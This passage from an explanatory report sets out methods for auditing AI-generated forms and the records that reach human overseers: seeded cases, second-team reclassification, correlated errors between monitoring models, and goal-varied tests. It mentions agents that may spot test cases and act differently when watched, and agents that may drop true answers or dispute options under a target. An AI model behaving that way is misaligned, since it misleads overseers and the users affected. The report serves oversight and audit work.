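A *seeded case* is a test submission whose true content the auditor knows in advance. The procedure has five steps:

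1. Write down the facts of a case and mark the one that should change the overseer's decision.
2. Submit the case through the ordinary channel.
3. Look for the marked fact in the stored record, in any summary, and on the screen the overseer normally uses.
4. Note the point at which it disappeared.
5. Remove the case from the organisation's figures and tell the team what happened.

An audit has to check what users see on screen as well as what is in the record, because a fact can be recorded and still go unseen, as happened with the patient's travel history in the Dallas Ebola case.

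Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, sent actors with scripted complaints to 59 clinicians in New Jersey. The clinicians had each agreed to four visits over 18 months but did not know when they would happen. The actors secretly recorded 217 visits, and the researchers compared the recordings with the clinicians' notes. Before the clinicians received any feedback, 18% of the checked tasks appeared in the notes although the clinician had not done them, compared with 16% afterwards. This part of the study had no comparison group, so something other than the feedback may have caused the small improvement. In each practice, a staff member who knew about the visits kept them out of billing and quality reports.

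Government auditors use the method too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented Native American tribes to test how the Small Business Administration (SBA) screened companies for a support programme. Nextgov's *GAO uses covert testing scheme to assess SBA screening processes* (2022) reports that the SBA tried to verify the fictitious tribes, although it had not yet written a procedure for doing so. GAO (2007) explains that after such tests, investigators tell the tested agency about the operation, share the results and, if necessary, suggest remedies.

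Researchers also used acted conversations to test seven AI scribes in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*. They gave the scribes eight recorded consultations and checked each summary against a transcript for omissions, inventions and mistakes. This covers how the conversation becomes a draft, but a full audit would also check what the next doctor sees.

Suppose an auditor submits 60 independent cases to a form and finds every marked fact on the overseer's screen. If the form lost 5% of such facts, the chance of 60 successes would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below about 5%. For more than 30 cases with no failures, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends estimating this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. To lower the limit to 1%,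 the auditor would need 300 cases without a failure.

Sixty versions of the duplicate sale would not count as 60 independent cases. The limit also applies only to the kinds of case the auditor sampled. When GAO used false identities to test centres in Head Start, a preschool programme, it warned that the results could not be generalised to the whole programme. Hand-picked hard cases help find faults, but estimating a loss rate requires a random sample of real cases.

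People may behave differently if they notice a test. Clinicians in New Jersey suspected that the patient was an actor in 19 visits, and their suspicions had no detectable link with their performance. This is only mildly reassuring, because they believed the patient was real in 73 visits and did not say what they believed about the other 125. HSToday reports that the GAO told the US airport security agency to examine what might affect the secrecy and consistency of its own tests.

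An AI agent may be more likely than a busy doctor to recognise a test case, since it can read every detail and may notice that an invented shop's accounts are suspiciously tidy. Auditors can reduce this risk by seeding live work with past cases whose true facts emerged later. They should then compare the forms the agent writes for seeded and live cases of the same kind. If "this figure is wrong" appears on 95% of the seeded forms but 70% of the live ones, a good result on the seeded cases is weak evidence of how the agent fills in forms in ordinary use.

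### Sorting the same material twice

Categories can lead an overseer to the wrong decision even when every fact reaches the record. To check for this, the auditor gives the original letters, recordings or descriptions to a second team, which classifies them without seeing the first team's categories. The auditor then asks what the organisation would do under each classification.

*Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (Jabin, 2026) gives the example of a doctor whose hospital software lets the same drug order go through twice. Depending on the scheme, this is a medication error, a user's mistake, a workflow issue or a software design problem. The label matters if the hospital would retrain the doctor for a user's mistake but change the screen for a design problem. If it would respond the same way to both, the auditor can ignore the disagreement.

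Safety researchers already apply several schemes to one event. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* uses five on a single account of lost monitoring data in a heart intensive care unit. Checking whether the organisation's decision would change with the scheme remains mostly a proposal.

The second team has its own categories, and Jabin argues that a more detailed scheme moves the limits of classification without removing them. Using a language model to sort doesn't remove them either, because the result is still a set of categories. This is a good argument against treating the second scheme as the truth, but an auditor only needs a scheme that differs enough to reveal a distinction somebody cares about. The people affected can help choose which distinctions to check. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related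 patient safety incidents* uses ready-made schemes and also looks for themes in the raw material.

Raw material raises privacy problems. The three doctors who withdrew from the study by Berdahl and colleagues did so over privacy. Withdrawals can also distort an audit if the people with the worst records are the most likely to leave. For *Lost in transcription*, researchers filmed hospital ward rounds with the consent of staff and patients. Only the investigators watched the videos, and the transcripts left out identifying details. Removing names gives less protection to people with unusual stories, and those are the cases an audit is meant to find. The organisation should therefore also limit who reads the material and delete its copies afterwards.

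A second model would be cheaper than a second team, but it may miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

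Suppose each of two models misses 10% of the system faults in a pile of complaints. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of the faults. If the correlation between their misses is 0.25, both miss about 3.3%. At a correlation of 0.77, both miss about 7.9%, so the second model adds very little.

These shared mistakes never appear among the complaints on which the two models disagree, so a person has to read a random sample of the ones on which they agree. As an alternative, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tried probes that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

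### Giving the designer different goals

An auditor can also test whether an agent's goals affect the forms it writes. The auditor gives the agent the same situations several times with different instructions, such as to interrupt users less, finish more tasks, or record the facts accurately. One set of instructions should contain no goal. People who don't know which instructions produced each form then check whether it includes a true answer, a way to dispute the question, and a default.

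For example, an agent might be given no target when it writes forms for 200 situations, and a target of fewer interruptions when it writes forms for another 200 chosen at random from the same pool. If 40 forms in the first group and 70 in the second offer no true answer, the rate is 20% without the target and 35% with it. The 95% interval for the increase is roughly 6 to 24 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

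If the rates are the same, the forms may still be bad, because the agent could have learned in training to avoid refusals and changing its instructions might make no difference. The test is most useful before a company gives its agent a new target. The shopping-page audit by Chen and colleagues compared instructions this way, but for approval prompts and incident reports the method is still only a proposal.

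### When every user gets a different form

All these tests are harder when an agent writes a new form for each person, because an auditor who walks through one form learns little about the next. The auditor has to test the particular combination of model, instructions and tools that generates the forms, by sampling what it produces.

The auditor first collects cases from real use and adds some known hard ones. The agent writes several forms for each case, because its wording and options may vary, and a person checks every form against the facts. Five forms for each of 60 cases are not 300 independent tests, since a case that confuses the agent once may confuse it every time. If the agent wrote one form for each of 300 random cases and none had faults, the auditor could put the fault rate below about 1%, which could still mean up to 200 faulty forms a month from an agent that writes 20,000.

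The auditor should also test the form with the same facts but different users. If an agent offers a dispute option to a new customer but omits it for one who usually approves within two seconds, an auditor who tests only with new customers would miss the difference.

Simulated users make large samples practical. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), a language model tries to complete tasks through interfaces that another system has generated. The simulated user receives the interface's source code and the task's goal, which the paper acknowledges may make it more capable than a person who sees only the screen. For an audit, it should receive only the facts of its case and what appears on the screen. The paper's survey of human reviewers covered a selected set of consistently usable interfaces. An auditor would also need to include interfaces that failed.

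Testing a form with only one simulated user can also hide differences between people. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) used a panel of simulated people with different personalities to rate screenshots. The panel's ratings had a correlation of 0.922 with human ratings, compared with 0.716 for a single automated judge. Groups of users agreed on which models were best overall but disagreed sharply on particular qualities. These ratings were opinions of screenshots, though, and a form that looks clear to everyone can still lack a true answer. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) notes that general-purpose models match human judgments of interfaces only moderately well, so people should check part of any automated audit.

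An audit's results stop being valid when the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools. Between audits, the company can keep a random sample of the forms in use, with people's answers, and check whether the forms still resemble the ones it tested.

### A minimal audit for a small organisation

A charity or small business can't run all of these tests. With 100 users a month, a tenth of them would make an open group of ten people, and a problem that affects 12% of users would have a 28% chance of not appearing in it. Experiments with different goals are a job for the company that supplies the agent, and customers can ask to see the results. The remaining methods work on a small scale:

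| When | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Ten people with difficult past cases try the form, in two rounds of five | 5 hours, at 30 minutes each |
| Every month | Read the "other" answers, count refusals and abandoned forms, and phone 20 people, including some who chose ordinary answers | 3 hours 20 minutes for the calls, at 10 minutes each |
| Every month | Follow ten seeded cases to the overseer's screen | 2 hours 30 minutes, at 15 minutes each |
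| Twice a year | Someone outside the team re-sorts 50 original answers and checks whether any decision would change | 2 hours 30 minutes, at 3 minutes each |

On these assumptions, the first month takes about two working days. If the agent writes a different form for each user, the people in the first row should each try several forms. After six months without a loss, the seeded cases add up to the 60 needed for the 5% limit, provided they are independent and nobody has changed the agent or the form. An organisation with only one free afternoon should start with the first round of walk-throughs, because they can reveal a missing answer before a user needs it.

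Before an audit begins, somebody with the authority to change the form should agree to act on the results. In a 2010 experiment, the Census Bureau found that combining its questions on race and Hispanic origin cut "Some Other Race" answers from as much as 7% to under half a percent, and its 2015 test confirmed that the combined question worked better. The bureau needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to use it. NPR's *The 2nd largest racial group in the U.S. is some other race* (2021) reports that OMB made no public decision on the change during Donald Trump's first term. The bureau asked the old questions again in 2020, and "Some Other Race" became the country's second-largest racial category.
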